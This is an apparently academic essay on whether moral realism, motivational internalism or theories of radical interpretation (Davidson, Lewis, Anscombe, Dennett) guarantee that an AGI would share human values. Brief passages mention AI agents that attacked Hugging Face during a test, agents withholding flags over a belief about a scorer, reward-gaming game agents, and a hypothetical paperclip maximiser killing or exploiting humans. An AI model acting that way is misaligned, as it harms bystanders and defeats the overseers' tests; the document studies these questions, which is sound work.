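Yudkowsky's child-eating aliens could debate ethics for centuries and still eat children, because nothing they care about counts against it. But they may be wrong, as people were wrong to think that the Sun went round the Earth. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, every good enough reasoner might discover these truths and act on them, in which case an AGI would end up with good goals whatever it wanted at first.

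### Deutsch's moral realism

Deutsch and Harris are both moral realists. In their conversation, Harris described an argument he'd had with a bioethicist about whether one culture can judge another. He asked her to imagine an island where people remove the eyes of every third child because their scripture tells them to. She answered that you could never say they were wrong.

Deutsch thinks people deny moral truth because of a mistake about science. They assume knowledge has to come through the senses, and since no experiment can show that cruelty is wrong, they conclude there is nothing to know. As a critical rationalist, he thinks scientific knowledge doesn't come from the senses either, and that moral knowledge grows the same way. He accepts that you can't deduce what ought to be from what is, but says "we're not after deducing. We're after explaining."

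Harris starts from the well-being of conscious creatures. Deutsch thinks human well-being is a good approximation to what matters in most practical situations, but he would rather conclude this than assume it.

Deutsch told Naval that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge" when he was talking about how to stop children from taking dangerous drugs. He said that force doesn't work very well and that prevention is a matter of knowledge. The child lacks some of that knowledge, and the parents lack some too, since they don't know how to persuade the child. Out of context, the quote sounds like a claim that cruel people would be kind if they knew more, which would mean that a superintelligence would have to be very kind.

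The remark also fits a principle that Deutsch explained to Harris, that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. On this view, people who knew enough could get rid of any evil that a law of nature doesn't make inevitable. This doesn't imply that the wrongdoer is the one who lacks knowledge. A con man's victims might have kept their savings if they had known more about con men, but he may have known exactly what he was doing. The laws of nature don't forbid turning the Earth into paperclips either, so by Deutsch's principle the right knowledge would make that achievable too.

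### What the argument needs besides moral truth

To get from moral realism to an AGI that is safe for humans, we need several more claims:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Any good enough reasoner would find them.
3. Any reasoner that found them would act on them.
4. Acting on them would protect human survival and human interests.
5. Therefore any good enough reasoner would protect human survival and human interests.

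Someone can accept line 1 and reject any of the next three. Harris's own account of realism shows why line 2 needs a separate defence. He says that being a realist about something means admitting you might not know what you're missing. A person in Oxford in 1100 might never have heard of Africa, but Africa still existed. If moral truths exist in the same way, a mind could fail to find them.

Harris also pictures morality as a landscape with many peaks, each a different way for conscious beings to flourish. Deutsch added that you could stand on the highest mountain in Britain without knowing that Everest exists. So two civilisations could both escape misery and still settle on different peaks, with very different ideas of what to do next.

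### Would good reasoners find the moral truth?

Moral realists who expect every good reasoner to find moral truths often compare morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a number, but good reasoners find out a great deal about numbers. An AI would need mathematics to do anything impressive, so it would have to be good at discovering truths that aren't about physical objects. They argue that it would be odd if this ability worked on every subject except ethics.

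Realists can also explain why being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't mean we should expect a superintelligence to be one. We can imagine a genius who understands everything except that evolution happened, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be like that, because it would be clever enough to notice its mistake. Perhaps it would also notice that paperclips aren't worth devoting a universe to. Evolution gave humans brains that helped them survive and have children, but humans also used those brains to develop calculus and argue against slavery.

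The comparison with evolution denial works only if a mind with a bad aim would face problems that a good reasoner could notice. A biologist who rejects evolution will keep failing to explain fossils. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, explains why a moral mistake might cause no such problems. Drawing on the philosopher G. E. Moore, he says that two people could agree on all the facts of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong needn't have misunderstood the question or made a logical error.

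If people have moral knowledge anyway, it must come from something else, which philosophers have traditionally called intuition. Gibbard finds it hard to see how creatures like us could have such a power. Biologists can explain why we have eyes, because there was light to see and seeing it helped our ancestors. But moral truths, as Moore conceived them, aren't part of the natural world, so it is unclear how our evolution could have responded to them.

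A standard test case in this debate is the ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants other people to suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs and knows exactly how much his victims suffer. His desires fit together perfectly, and he would still have them after a lifetime of careful reflection. A realist says he is making a terrible mistake, but even if he were an excellent scientist, he would never discover it through his experiments.

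Realists can answer that an aim may be irrational even if it is consistent. Parfit wanted to show this with his example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Most people agree that the man's preference is crazy, but it doesn't depend on any mistake about the facts. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary name. If such a man is possible, people can have an irrational aim while knowing everything relevant to it, so we can't rely on knowledge to correct bad aims.

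The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes and replies to the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that the man isn't obviously irrational. If his indifference ended when Tuesday began, Street argues, he would spend the day trying to undo the plans he had made on Monday. If it lasted all day, he might be as detached from his pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he wouldn't really suffer, and his choice would make some sense.

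The post replies with a case that removes the detachment. Suppose a machine can give the man agony on Tuesday that feels just as bad as it would on any other day, if necessary by making him believe it's Wednesday. He must choose between this and moderate pain on the real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate pain, he cares about pain on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the agony, he seems as irrational as before.

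That seems right, but it depends on an intuition about pain that comes easily to people who have felt it. A mind that had never felt pain might not share that intuition. Even if every mind that suffers must care about its own suffering, we would need a further argument to show that such a mind must care about ours.

### Are our own moral intuitions reliable?

Our intuitions may not be a good guide to moral truth either. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary pill. If you learned that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like this pill because it gave us values that helped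 our ancestors reproduce, and would have done so whether or not those values were true.

Street made a well-known argument of this type in 2006. She thinks our values would be extremely unlikely to match moral truths independent of us, and concludes that moral facts depend on the attitudes of whoever makes moral judgements. On her view, creatures with a different evolutionary history could have had different attitudes, and therefore different moral facts. An AI with a very different history from ours might then reason perfectly and reach a different morality from ours.

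Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. Realists can reply that evolution happened to give us moral intuitions that are roughly right, but then an AI that never had those intuitions might have no starting point. They can also reply that reason is powerful enough to correct bad intuitions. This gives an AI a better chance of finding the truth, but also makes it more likely to discover that we are wrong. For example, Dale and Saad mention two philosophers who think that evolution undermines our selfish values but not impartial benevolence. An impartially benevolent AI wouldn't give special weight to humans.

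### Does knowing what is right make you want to do it?

Even an AI that found the moral truth might not care about it. A shoplifter might say that stealing is wrong and yet feel no reluctance at all to steal. According to motivational internalism, sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation to do or avoid it. An internalist would say that the shoplifter doesn't really think stealing is wrong, while an externalist would say that he may well think so and not care.

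In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung examines an argument that Häggström based on internalism in 2018. If there are moral truths that we can know, the argument goes, a superintelligence will know them. If internalism is also true, it will be motivated to act on them. If all of this is right, a superintelligence must be moral.

The two disputed premises, moral realism and internalism, are each fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both premises. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

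Many internalists also hold weaker views that wouldn't support the argument. Some say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others say that stronger desires can override this motivation, so an AI that had a slight desire to spare us but a much stronger desire to make paperclips would still make the paperclips.

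But Dung thinks Häggström's argument fails even if the strongest form of internalism is true. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory and are completely unmoved by it. One could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. She may just be using the word "wrong" for the things that other people call wrong.

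We can therefore use internalism to classify the professor's state of mind, but not to predict how she will behave. Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. A strong internalist can accept that this might happen and would add that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but Dung points out that this is "not comforting".

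A realist might reply that if killing really is wrong and the machine can't sincerely believe it, then there is a truth the machine doesn't know, and a superintelligence shouldn't have such gaps. But on the internalist's account, thinking harder can't fill this gap, because the machine lacks the motivation. The more a moral belief requires wanting to act on it, the less reason we have to expect intelligence alone to produce it.

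The universality thesis doesn't help the realist here, because the professor can also follow every explanation of why killing is wrong. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can therefore be true even if there are moral facts and every superintelligence knows them.

Gibbard thinks that concluding you ought to help a man in need is much like deciding to help him. For him, thinking that an act is morally wrong, rather than silly, is roughly thinking that it would be right for other people to resent it and for the person who did it to feel guilty. If you eat a piece of cake that Gibbard was hoping for, he may feel a flash of resentment, then remember that you had as much right to it as he did, and calm down. We use moral language partly to manage feelings like these. An AI without resentment or guilt could learn to predict exactly when people think resentment is justified, but it would have no such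 feelings to manage.

### Are intelligence and morality connected in practice?

Some philosophers accept that a superintelligence could be immoral, but still expect intelligence and morality to develop together. According to Dung, Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to what matters morally may have a common root. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence. Railton didn't claim this would be true of every possible superintelligence.

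People use psychopaths as evidence on both sides. Railton points to their cognitive deficits as a sign that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists, who know what is right and don't care. Their learning problems could arise because human brains happen to use some of the same parts for emotion and learning. In that case, an AI with a different design might have no such problems, even if it cared as little about morality as a psychopath does.

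Dung finds some evidence against Railton in reinforcement learning, because developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, even a stupid one. Systems that play video games often learn to score without playing properly, such as by circling endlessly, and they become very good at it. Dung treats the reward as roughly the system's final goal and concludes that skill and goals are independent in these systems.

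But running a paperclip empire is far more complicated than playing a video game. Dung says it is an open question whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems using any reward they liked. Perhaps only some rewards would produce general intelligence, and perhaps those rewards would also produce some decency. Nobody has shown this, but it is the best hope for Railton's view.

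Dung also has to explain why people often revise their final goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. One of his answers is that our real final goals may be basic drives such as breathing and eating, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause. His other answer is that humans and AIs are very different, so what is true of our goals may not be true of theirs. That is fair, but it means nobody can settle whether a superintelligence would revise its goals by studying humans alone.

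People outside philosophy may be making Railton's assumption without arguing for it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, worry about an unspoken belief that AI will become safer and more moral as it performs better.

### Would the moral truth favour humans?

An AI that found the moral truth and acted on it might still be bad for us. Deutsch told Harris that he can imagine situations in which it would be right for the whole human race to commit suicide, though he didn't say what they were and clearly wasn't recommending it. If human extinction could ever be right, a perfectly moral AI is not guaranteed to keep us alive. Dung accepts this in a footnote, saying that if our extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might cause it, and we probably ought not to resist.

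Some familiar moral theories could lead to that conclusion. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. If he was right, an AI might improve the universe by replacing us with beings that feel more pleasure and take up less space.

Our treatment of animals is a less exotic example. Dale and Saad mention an argument that some of our values come from a bias in favour of our own species and are therefore unjustified. An AI that accepted this might give a pig's pain as much weight as a similar pain in a human. It might then close every factory farm in the world and restrict people in many other ways. This might be a great improvement, but it would be hard to say that the AI shared our goals.

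Dale and Saad also warn that an AI could change its values in response to an argument like this even if the argument is bad. Even if realists are right that the moral truth is on our side, an AI could make mistakes on its way to that truth, as people have throughout history, and it might have a great deal of power while making them.

Someone could consistently hold that if the moral truth conflicts with what we want, we should be glad that an AI has found it. But this position replaces the claim that an AGI would want what we want with the claim that it would want what we ought to want.

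### Does inquiry need values of its own?

Realists might avoid many of these problems by starting with the values that people need to discover anything. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski's *Science and Human Values* (1956) is the classic source for the idea that inquiry requires values. If that idea is right, an AGI would have to hold some values to be good at science, and nobody would need to persuade it to adopt them.

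Similarly, Harris told Deutsch that you can't establish even a plain fact without caring about evidence and logical consistency, and Deutsch agreed. Harris thinks this undermines the usual sharp division between facts and values. He describes science as the part of our culture where people compete to find out how they might be fooling themselves and each other.

Deutsch gave Harris an argument that starts from inquiry and ends with the abolition of slavery. It runs roughly like this:

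1. Any of our ideas could be wrong, including our moral ideas.
2. So protecting the means of correcting errors is more important than protecting any particular idea.
3. So institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are immoral, since they could be right only if we already knew the final truth.
4. Slavery is such an institution, so it is an abomination.

Deutsch said he could reach this conclusion without assuming that all humans are equal. He didn't explain why slavery suppresses the growth of knowledge, but presumably he meant that slaves can't act on their own ideas or criticise their masters'. The argument might also apply to how an AGI treats humans. An AGI that knows it could be wrong has a reason to keep other minds around to find its mistakes, and it would lose billions of possible critics if it killed us.

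This is probably the best argument for linking good thinking to good behaviour, because it doesn't depend on a mysterious intuition. But the claim in line 2 that correcting errors is "more important" is incomplete, because it leaves out the purpose. Correcting errors matters to someone who wants to know what is right because it helps them find out. A paperclip maximiser wants to correct its errors about ore and wire, so it will protect whatever helps it do that, but it has no use for people who tell it that paperclips are the wrong goal.

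It also needn't treat its critics well. It could keep a few metallurgists alive to check its plans until it had built something better at checking them. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI kinder, one of which is that kindness would serve its other goals. It concludes that these are either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design the AI for it.

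### Honest with colleagues and cruel to everyone else

Inquirers do seem to need some honesty and tolerance among themselves. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the authorities dismissed or imprisoned many biologists who disagreed. This severely damaged Soviet biology, as Deutsch would expect.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in 1961. Its engineers had to be able to tell each other that a rocket design was bad, but they didn't have to be able to criticize the government. In Nazi Germany, engineers developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and the regime forced concentration camp prisoners to build it. Thousands of the prisoners died. The project would have failed if the engineers had lied to each other about why their test rockets exploded, but their treatment of the prisoners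 didn't make it fail.

The tolerance of the Enlightenment, Deutsch's favourite example of a critical tradition, didn't extend to everyone. While it flourished in eighteenth-century Europe, European ships carried millions of Africans into slavery. Enlightenment ideas later helped people argue against the slave trade, which supports Deutsch's view that criticism can improve morality. But for generations, many people who valued free inquiry for themselves saw no need to extend it to slaves.

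Deutsch could reply that all these societies would have learned more if they had been freer, which is very likely true. The Nazis drove many excellent physicists out of Germany, and nobody knows what the slaves might have discovered if they had been free. But a society can waste a lot of talent and still be dangerous. An AGI wouldn't need to do the best possible science to defeat us, only better science than ours.

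Great scientists may be less likely than other people to support tyrants. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Dung considers the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, though historians still disagree about how much he sympathised with the regime.

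This is some evidence that intelligence and decency go together in humans, but it is hard to know how much. Many of the great scientists were Jewish, so they had an obvious reason to oppose the Nazis, and many others had Jewish friends and colleagues. They also had human feelings and grew up in societies that taught them to value kindness. We can't tell from their example what equally brilliant minds would do without those ties, feelings and upbringing.

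The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved rather like the rocket engineers. Their generosity towards each other made them better at attacking a company that had nothing to do with their test.

An AGI could form a scientific community out of copies of itself, which would criticise each other's theories freely and honestly. The copies might share its blind spots, which would give it some reason to value minds unlike its own. But it could meet that need by keeping a few humans to consult, without leaving the rest of us in charge of the planet.

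## Can we interpret a mind at all unless it shares many of our values?

People who describe a paperclip maximiser assume that a mind could have beliefs much like ours but a completely different final goal. The philosopher Donald Davidson gives a reason to doubt this in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He thought we can find out what people believe, want and mean only by assuming that they mostly agree with us, about values as well as facts.

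If he was right, the universality thesis would be much more reassuring:

1. Humans can understand any AGI.
2. Humans can understand a mind only if it shares many of their values.
3. So any AGI would share many human values.

This argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on how anyone raises an AGI or on whether it would discover moral truths. But line 2 doesn't specify which values a mind has to share, or how many.

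### Starting from nothing

Suppose you meet a man whose language nobody has translated. You could work out what his sentences meant if you knew what he believed, or what he believed if you knew what his sentences meant, but at first you know neither. Davidson called the task of finding out both at once "radical interpretation", in a 1973 paper of that name.

His example was a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". An interpreter who knows no German can't use Kurt's beliefs as evidence, because she is still trying to discover them. But she can often tell that he accepts a sentence as true, and she can see that it is raining. If Kurt and his neighbours accept the sentence when it rains and reject it when it doesn't, she can guess that it means "It's raining".

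Her guess assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather. He might instead mean that the sun is shining and be wrong every time. To rule this out, the interpreter relies on the principle of charity, Davidson's rule that to interpret someone we must take them to be largely right and rational by our own standards. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, insists that charity is "not an option" but a requirement, because an interpreter who refused to assume that Kurt was right about most things couldn't begin to interpret him.

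Charity allows for mistakes. Davidson imagines a ketch sailing past while your friend admires "that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place. If your friend had a poor view, he probably mistook the ketch for a yawl, but if he had a good view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You either attribute a false belief to him or change your translation, depending on which makes more sense of him.

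### Working out what someone wants

In *Expressing Evaluations*, a 1984 lecture, Davidson added desires to the method. His example is a climber who wants to see into the next valley. She can climb K1, which is easy but might not have the view, or K2, which is harder but certain to have it. Suppose she assigns a value of 1 to climbing K1 and seeing the valley, 0 to climbing K1 without seeing it, and 0.5 to climbing K2. She will choose K1 if she thinks the chance of a view from it is better than a half. So if you know what she values, you can infer something about what she believes from her choice.

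A radical interpreter doesn't know what the climber values either. Davidson's solution builds on work by Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey on the theory of rational choice. It runs roughly like this:

1. Record which of the agent's sentences it would rather have true, without knowing what any of them mean.
2. Look for patterns in these preferences that reveal the agent's expression for "not both". You can use this to define "not", "and" and "or".
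3. Calculate from the same preferences how probable the agent thinks each sentence is, and how much it wants each one to be true.
4. Match the sentences to the world. If the agent finds a sentence probable when and only when rain is falling nearby, translate it as "It's raining".
5. Use the translations to say what the agent believes and wants.

Step 3 is the surprising one. Davidson points out that he might be equally glad to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. But he would be far more upset to learn that the first was false, because he was already almost certain of it. In Jeffrey's theory, the value V of learning that a sentence S is true and the value of learning that it is false balance out once you weight them by their probabilities:

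P(S) × V(S) + P(not S) × V(not S) = 0

Suppose news of peace and news of finding a quarter are each worth 1 point. If news of war is worth −9,999 points, the probability of peace must be 0.9999, since 0.9999 × 1 = 0.0001 × 9,999. If news of not finding a quarter is worth only about −0.01 points, the probability of finding one must be about 1 per cent.

The calculation works whatever the agent wants. A paperclip maximiser might want to avoid a wire shortage as much as we want to avoid a war, and an interpreter could work out its probabilities in the same way. Davidson accepts that the theory limits only how preferences fit together and that "there are no restrictions on particular preferences".

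### From shared beliefs to shared values

Davidson nevertheless concluded that all creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us". He argued that we identify what people think about, and what they want, by finding what causes their thoughts and desires. An interpreter has to assume that the things around her cause roughly the same desires in other people as in her. We learn what "How brave!" means much as we learn what "Rain!" means, by noticing what people apply the words to.

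In *The Objectivity of Values* (1995), from the same collection, he went further. He thought that if two people seem to disagree about a value, and neither ignorance nor confusion explains it, one of them has misinterpreted the other. He expected people who knew all the facts and fully understood each other to agree on their basic values. He also denied that we could first learn a people's language and then find out whether they share our values, because by the time we understand their words we must already have a great deal in common with them.

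This argument is more convincing for beliefs than for desires. If nothing connected Kurt's sentence with rain, it wouldn't be about rain. But once the interpreter knows the sentence is about rain, she can discover that Kurt loves rain, hates it or doesn't care. In Davidson's own method, charity about beliefs gives her the translations at step 4, and she then uses them to find out what the agent wants. Neither of these steps requires the agent to want what she wants.

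A defender of Davidson could say that nobody could recognise the preferences of an agent with strange enough desires. That might be true of a creature that never seemed to choose anything. But a paperclip maximiser's preferences would be easier to recognise than most people's, because it always picks the plan it expects to produce more paperclips.

Davidson also mentions research on how an adult with a severely damaged amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, may notice a sudden loud noise without the usual emotional response. He used this to illustrate the difference between believing and desiring. It also shows that someone can perceive what we perceive without minding it, and nobody concludes that the patient means something else by "noise".

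Some philosophers think Davidson overstated the need for charity even about beliefs. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if Davidson were right, the sceptic's worry that there might be no external world could never arise, which McGinn considers absurd. Davidson would not have been persuaded, because he thought such general doubts make no sense.

Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, more usefully suggests that interpreters need charity to prepare a first, rough translation, which they can then revise as they learn more about the people they are interpreting, including how irrational some of them are. With a paperclip maximiser, an interpreter could start from agreement about ore and the weather, then use the words she had learned to find out what the machine wants to do with the ore.

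### Lewis on shared final goals

The American philosopher David Lewis set a similar problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Suppose you know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the movements of his particles, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy. Under one, the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea.

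Another of the six is a principle of charity, and it comes closer than Davidson's to what line 2 needs. It requires a single set of basic intrinsic values behind both Karl's desires and ours:

- basic values + our beliefs → our desires
- the same basic values + Karl's beliefs → Karl's desires

Basic intrinsic values are roughly what Bostrom calls final goals. If this principle held strictly, any mind we could interpret would share our final goals, and it would want different things only because its beliefs differed from ours.

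But Lewis said the principle holds only approximately. Karl's training may have changed his basic values, and he may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis wanted interpreters to allow for this and not to apply the principle too strictly. Liking raw eel is a much smaller difference in values than wanting to turn the Earth into paperclips, and Lewis didn't say how large a difference the principle allows. An AGI's training could also differ from ours much more than Karl's did.

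Being charitable about values can also make it harder to be charitable about beliefs. Imagine a machine that strips the steel beds out of a hospital and makes them into paperclips. On one interpretation, it wants paperclips. On a more charitable view of its values, it wants people to be healthy but mistakenly believes that paperclips cure disease.

| What the machine does | If it wants paperclips | If it wants people to be healthy |
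|---|---|---|
| Turns hospital beds into paperclips | Makes sense | Makes sense if it thinks paperclips cure disease |
| Correctly predicts the results of every medical trial | Makes sense | Hard to square with that belief |
| Refuses to give up one box of paperclips for a drug that would save thousands | Makes sense | Makes sense only if it thinks the box would save more |

An interpreter can charitably assume that a machine shares our values, but she then has to attribute more and more ridiculous beliefs to it to explain what it does. A stupid machine might really have such beliefs. But the better a machine is at predicting the world, the less of its behavior she can explain by false beliefs, so she would have to conclude that a superintelligence had different values from ours.

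Lewis accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally correct. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. So in some cases there may be no fact about whether a machine has odd values or odd beliefs, though the patients would lose their beds under either interpretation.

He also thought Davidson's method relied too much on language. He preferred to start with everything Karl does, treat his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and work out what his sentences mean later. This seems wise for machines that learned to talk from human writing, because they might describe their aims in our words while doing something quite different.

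Lewis later changed his mind about interpreting Karl in isolation from other people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In working calculators of that model, a certain electronic state means that register 17 holds a particular number. The state means the same thing in the faulty one, even though it doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, Karl might count as wanting fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if you would never guess it from his behaviour.

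This makes it easier for Lewis to explain how a human could have very unusual desires, since we interpret each person partly by reference to other people. But an AGI with a new design would belong to a different kind, and its interpreters would have to start with that kind. If every copy of it tried to make paperclips, they would have no normal, kindly copies as evidence that it really wanted something better.

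### Interpreting real machines

When the agents that attacked Hugging Face held back the correct flags, Wijk and colleagues explained this strange behaviour by attributing to the agents a false belief about the scorer. Davidson recommends this kind of interpretation, which makes baffling behaviour understandable as a mistake. The investigators had to assume that the agents were fairly rational and wanted to pass, but they didn't have to share that goal.

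The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed doing this much more systematically. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. He challenges them to build "thought logging" systems, which would record an AI's attitudes over time, and he considers philosophical theories of interpretation among the possible methods. If thought logging worked, it could record a desire that nobody reading the log shared.

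### A saucer of mud

Some philosophers think we can't understand a desire at all unless we can see something good about its object. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If you ask him what for, he says he just wants it. You would probably try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he would enjoy having a thing of his own. If he insists that nothing about it seems desirable to him, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

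Warren Quinn gave a similar example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place*. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear music or the news and doesn't mind silence. Quinn argued that this urge gives the man no reason to turn on radios and doesn't even make sense of what he does.

A paperclip maximiser seems to resemble the radio man. Someone might argue that if Anscombe and Quinn are right, any AGI whose desires we could understand must want things we can see some good in.

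But Quinn's example works only if such a man is possible. Quinn was attacking the theory that desires give us reasons just by being desires, and he didn't deny that someone could have this urge. Anyone who knew about it could predict that the man would turn on the radios in an electrical shop, whether or not he had a reason to.

Anscombe's test is also easier to pass than it looks. She discussed Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil, be thou my good", and allowed that it could make sense, since Satan might see something good in never submitting to anyone. If that is enough, we can follow Satan's reasons without endorsing his aim. A paperclip maximiser might tell us, much as a stamp collector would about stamps, that it loves the shape of a paperclip or the sight of a growing heap.

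David Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, argued that people can want something without seeing any good in it. He thought Anscombe had made Satan too nice, because her Satan still pursues the good and is only mistaken about where to find it. For Velleman, to want something is to treat it as something to bring about, which is different from judging it to be good. People in despair sometimes want to do something because it is bad or pointless. A man in that state might wreck the one part of his life that was going well, and his friends could understand this without thinking he saw any good in it.

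Anscombe's defenders could reply that his friends understand him because they have been unhappy themselves, whereas nobody has ever longed for paperclips. This is a fair point about sympathy, since we might never know what it was like to want what the machine wanted, if it was like anything. But we could still find out what it wanted and follow its plans for getting it, which is all the universality thesis requires.

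### One decisive difference

Daniel Dennett's account of interpretation requires even less agreement. He distinguishes three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. You can use physics to calculate what its circuits will do, but that would take far too long. You can predict its moves from how its designers meant it to work. Or you can take what he calls the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and work out what such an agent would do. Players who want to beat a chess computer generally take the intentional stance.

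A chess player who takes the intentional stance toward a computer treats it as having the goal of winning, which she is trying to frustrate. She must share some of its standards, such as that it is usually bad to lose a queen for nothing, but two players can agree on all of these and still disagree about who should win. This is also true of two human players, who certainly have minds, so the point holds even if, as Davidson might say, the computer doesn't really have goals or beliefs.

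Davidson could also say that chess players share many other values, and that their disagreement is trivial by comparison. Suppose you asked an engineer and a paperclip maximiser a thousand questions about which of two things was better. Ten are about whether to keep humans alive when they get in the way, and the rest are about things like valves, bridges and the quality of wire. The engineer and the machine might agree on all but those ten. By that count they would share almost all their values, but the machine would still kill the engineer if she was in its way.

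The number 990 depends on which questions you ask, so it can't show how similar two minds are. But Davidson's argument has the same difficulty, because he doesn't say how to count values either. He would probably reply that humanity's survival is one of the "leading values" that every mind must share. His test for a leading value is how much we rely on it to make sense of someone. Consistency passes, since we couldn't interpret people who contradicted themselves all the time. But humanity's survival doesn't seem to pass, because we have no trouble understanding people who campaign for humans to stop having children and die out peacefully.

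Davidson's claim that a value difference must come from ignorance, confusion or bad interpretation is harder to answer, because it would rule out the coherent Caligula, who knows all the facts and still wants people to suffer. But a machine's strange goal could have another explanation. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser wants paperclips because its programmers made a mistake, without necessarily being confused itself.

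Davidson could also retranslate the machine's words. If it calls every paperclip factory "good" and every hospital "bad", perhaps it doesn't mean what we mean by those words, just as the friend who admired the yawl may have been using the word differently. Then the machine and the hospital's patients wouldn't disagree about what is good, because they would be talking about different things, but they would still both want the beds. Davidson pointed out that when people throw rocks or shoot at each other, they needn't be disputing whether anything is true.

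Yudkowsky's story about the child-eating aliens, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), describes a conflict between minds that understand each other well. A human spaceship meets the child-eaters and then a third species, the Superhappies, who have got rid of their own suffering. All three can translate each other's messages and explain their values. The humans want to stop the child-eaters from eating their children. The Superhappies want that too, but they are horrified that humans let their children feel pain, so they plan to change all three species. In one of the two endings, some humans blow up a star, along with the human colony around it, to stop the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity.

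All three species can negotiate and care about others of their own kind, and the child-eaters also value honour and friendship. Davidson expected this sort of agreement, but it doesn't prevent the conflict. Davidson could fairly object that the translations work only because Yudkowsky wrote that they did. But in real wars, people often fight neighbours who speak their language and whose aims they understand.

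### If a system with alien aims has no mind

Davidson could also deny that a machine had a mind if its aims were alien enough. He wrote that a creature we couldn't in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values is "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". In two essays on computers from 1990, he argued that a program could represent ends and strategies without the computer having any, and that a machine would need a history of dealing with people and with things in the world to mean anything by its words.

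On this view, every AGI might share many of our values, because we would refuse to call anything else an AGI. But that choice of words would not make the machine any safer. Chess programs beat the best human players whether or not they really want to win, and smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without wanting anything. A machine that turns hospitals into paperclips would still have to be stopped, even if we needed a word other than "goal" for what causes its behavior.

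Davidson's argument is about when an interpreter can say that something has thoughts. It doesn't show what it takes to be good at science, and a machine that failed his test might still be good at designing factories. A follower of Davidson could add that only a system with real thoughts could be good enough at science and planning to threaten us, so any machine that could defeat us would have to share our leading values. But that added claim doesn't follow from Davidson's argument.

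Denying that the machine has a mind also undermines the original argument. Line 1 is only the claim that humans can understand any AGI, so it wouldn't cover a machine that didn't count as one. The machine's builders would first have to find out whether it had a mind in Davidson's sense, and to do that they would have to work out what it was trying to do.

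## What does being able to follow an AI's reasoning change about the danger?

If people understand what an AGI is trying to do, they are much better off than if they had no idea, even when its goals conflict with theirs. They can see the conflict coming, argue with the machine, offer it a deal or try to correct its goals, though each of these remedies requires more than understanding.

### A week that lasts 20,000 years

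Noticing that an AI's goals have changed takes time, and a fast AI may not leave us much. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine artificial teenagers who are no more intelligent than we are but think a million times faster. In one week they would do a million weeks of thinking, which is about 19,000 years, close to the 20,000 Harris mentioned. If a thousand people divided the work perfectly and followed those thoughts at normal human speed, they would need about 19 years to finish.

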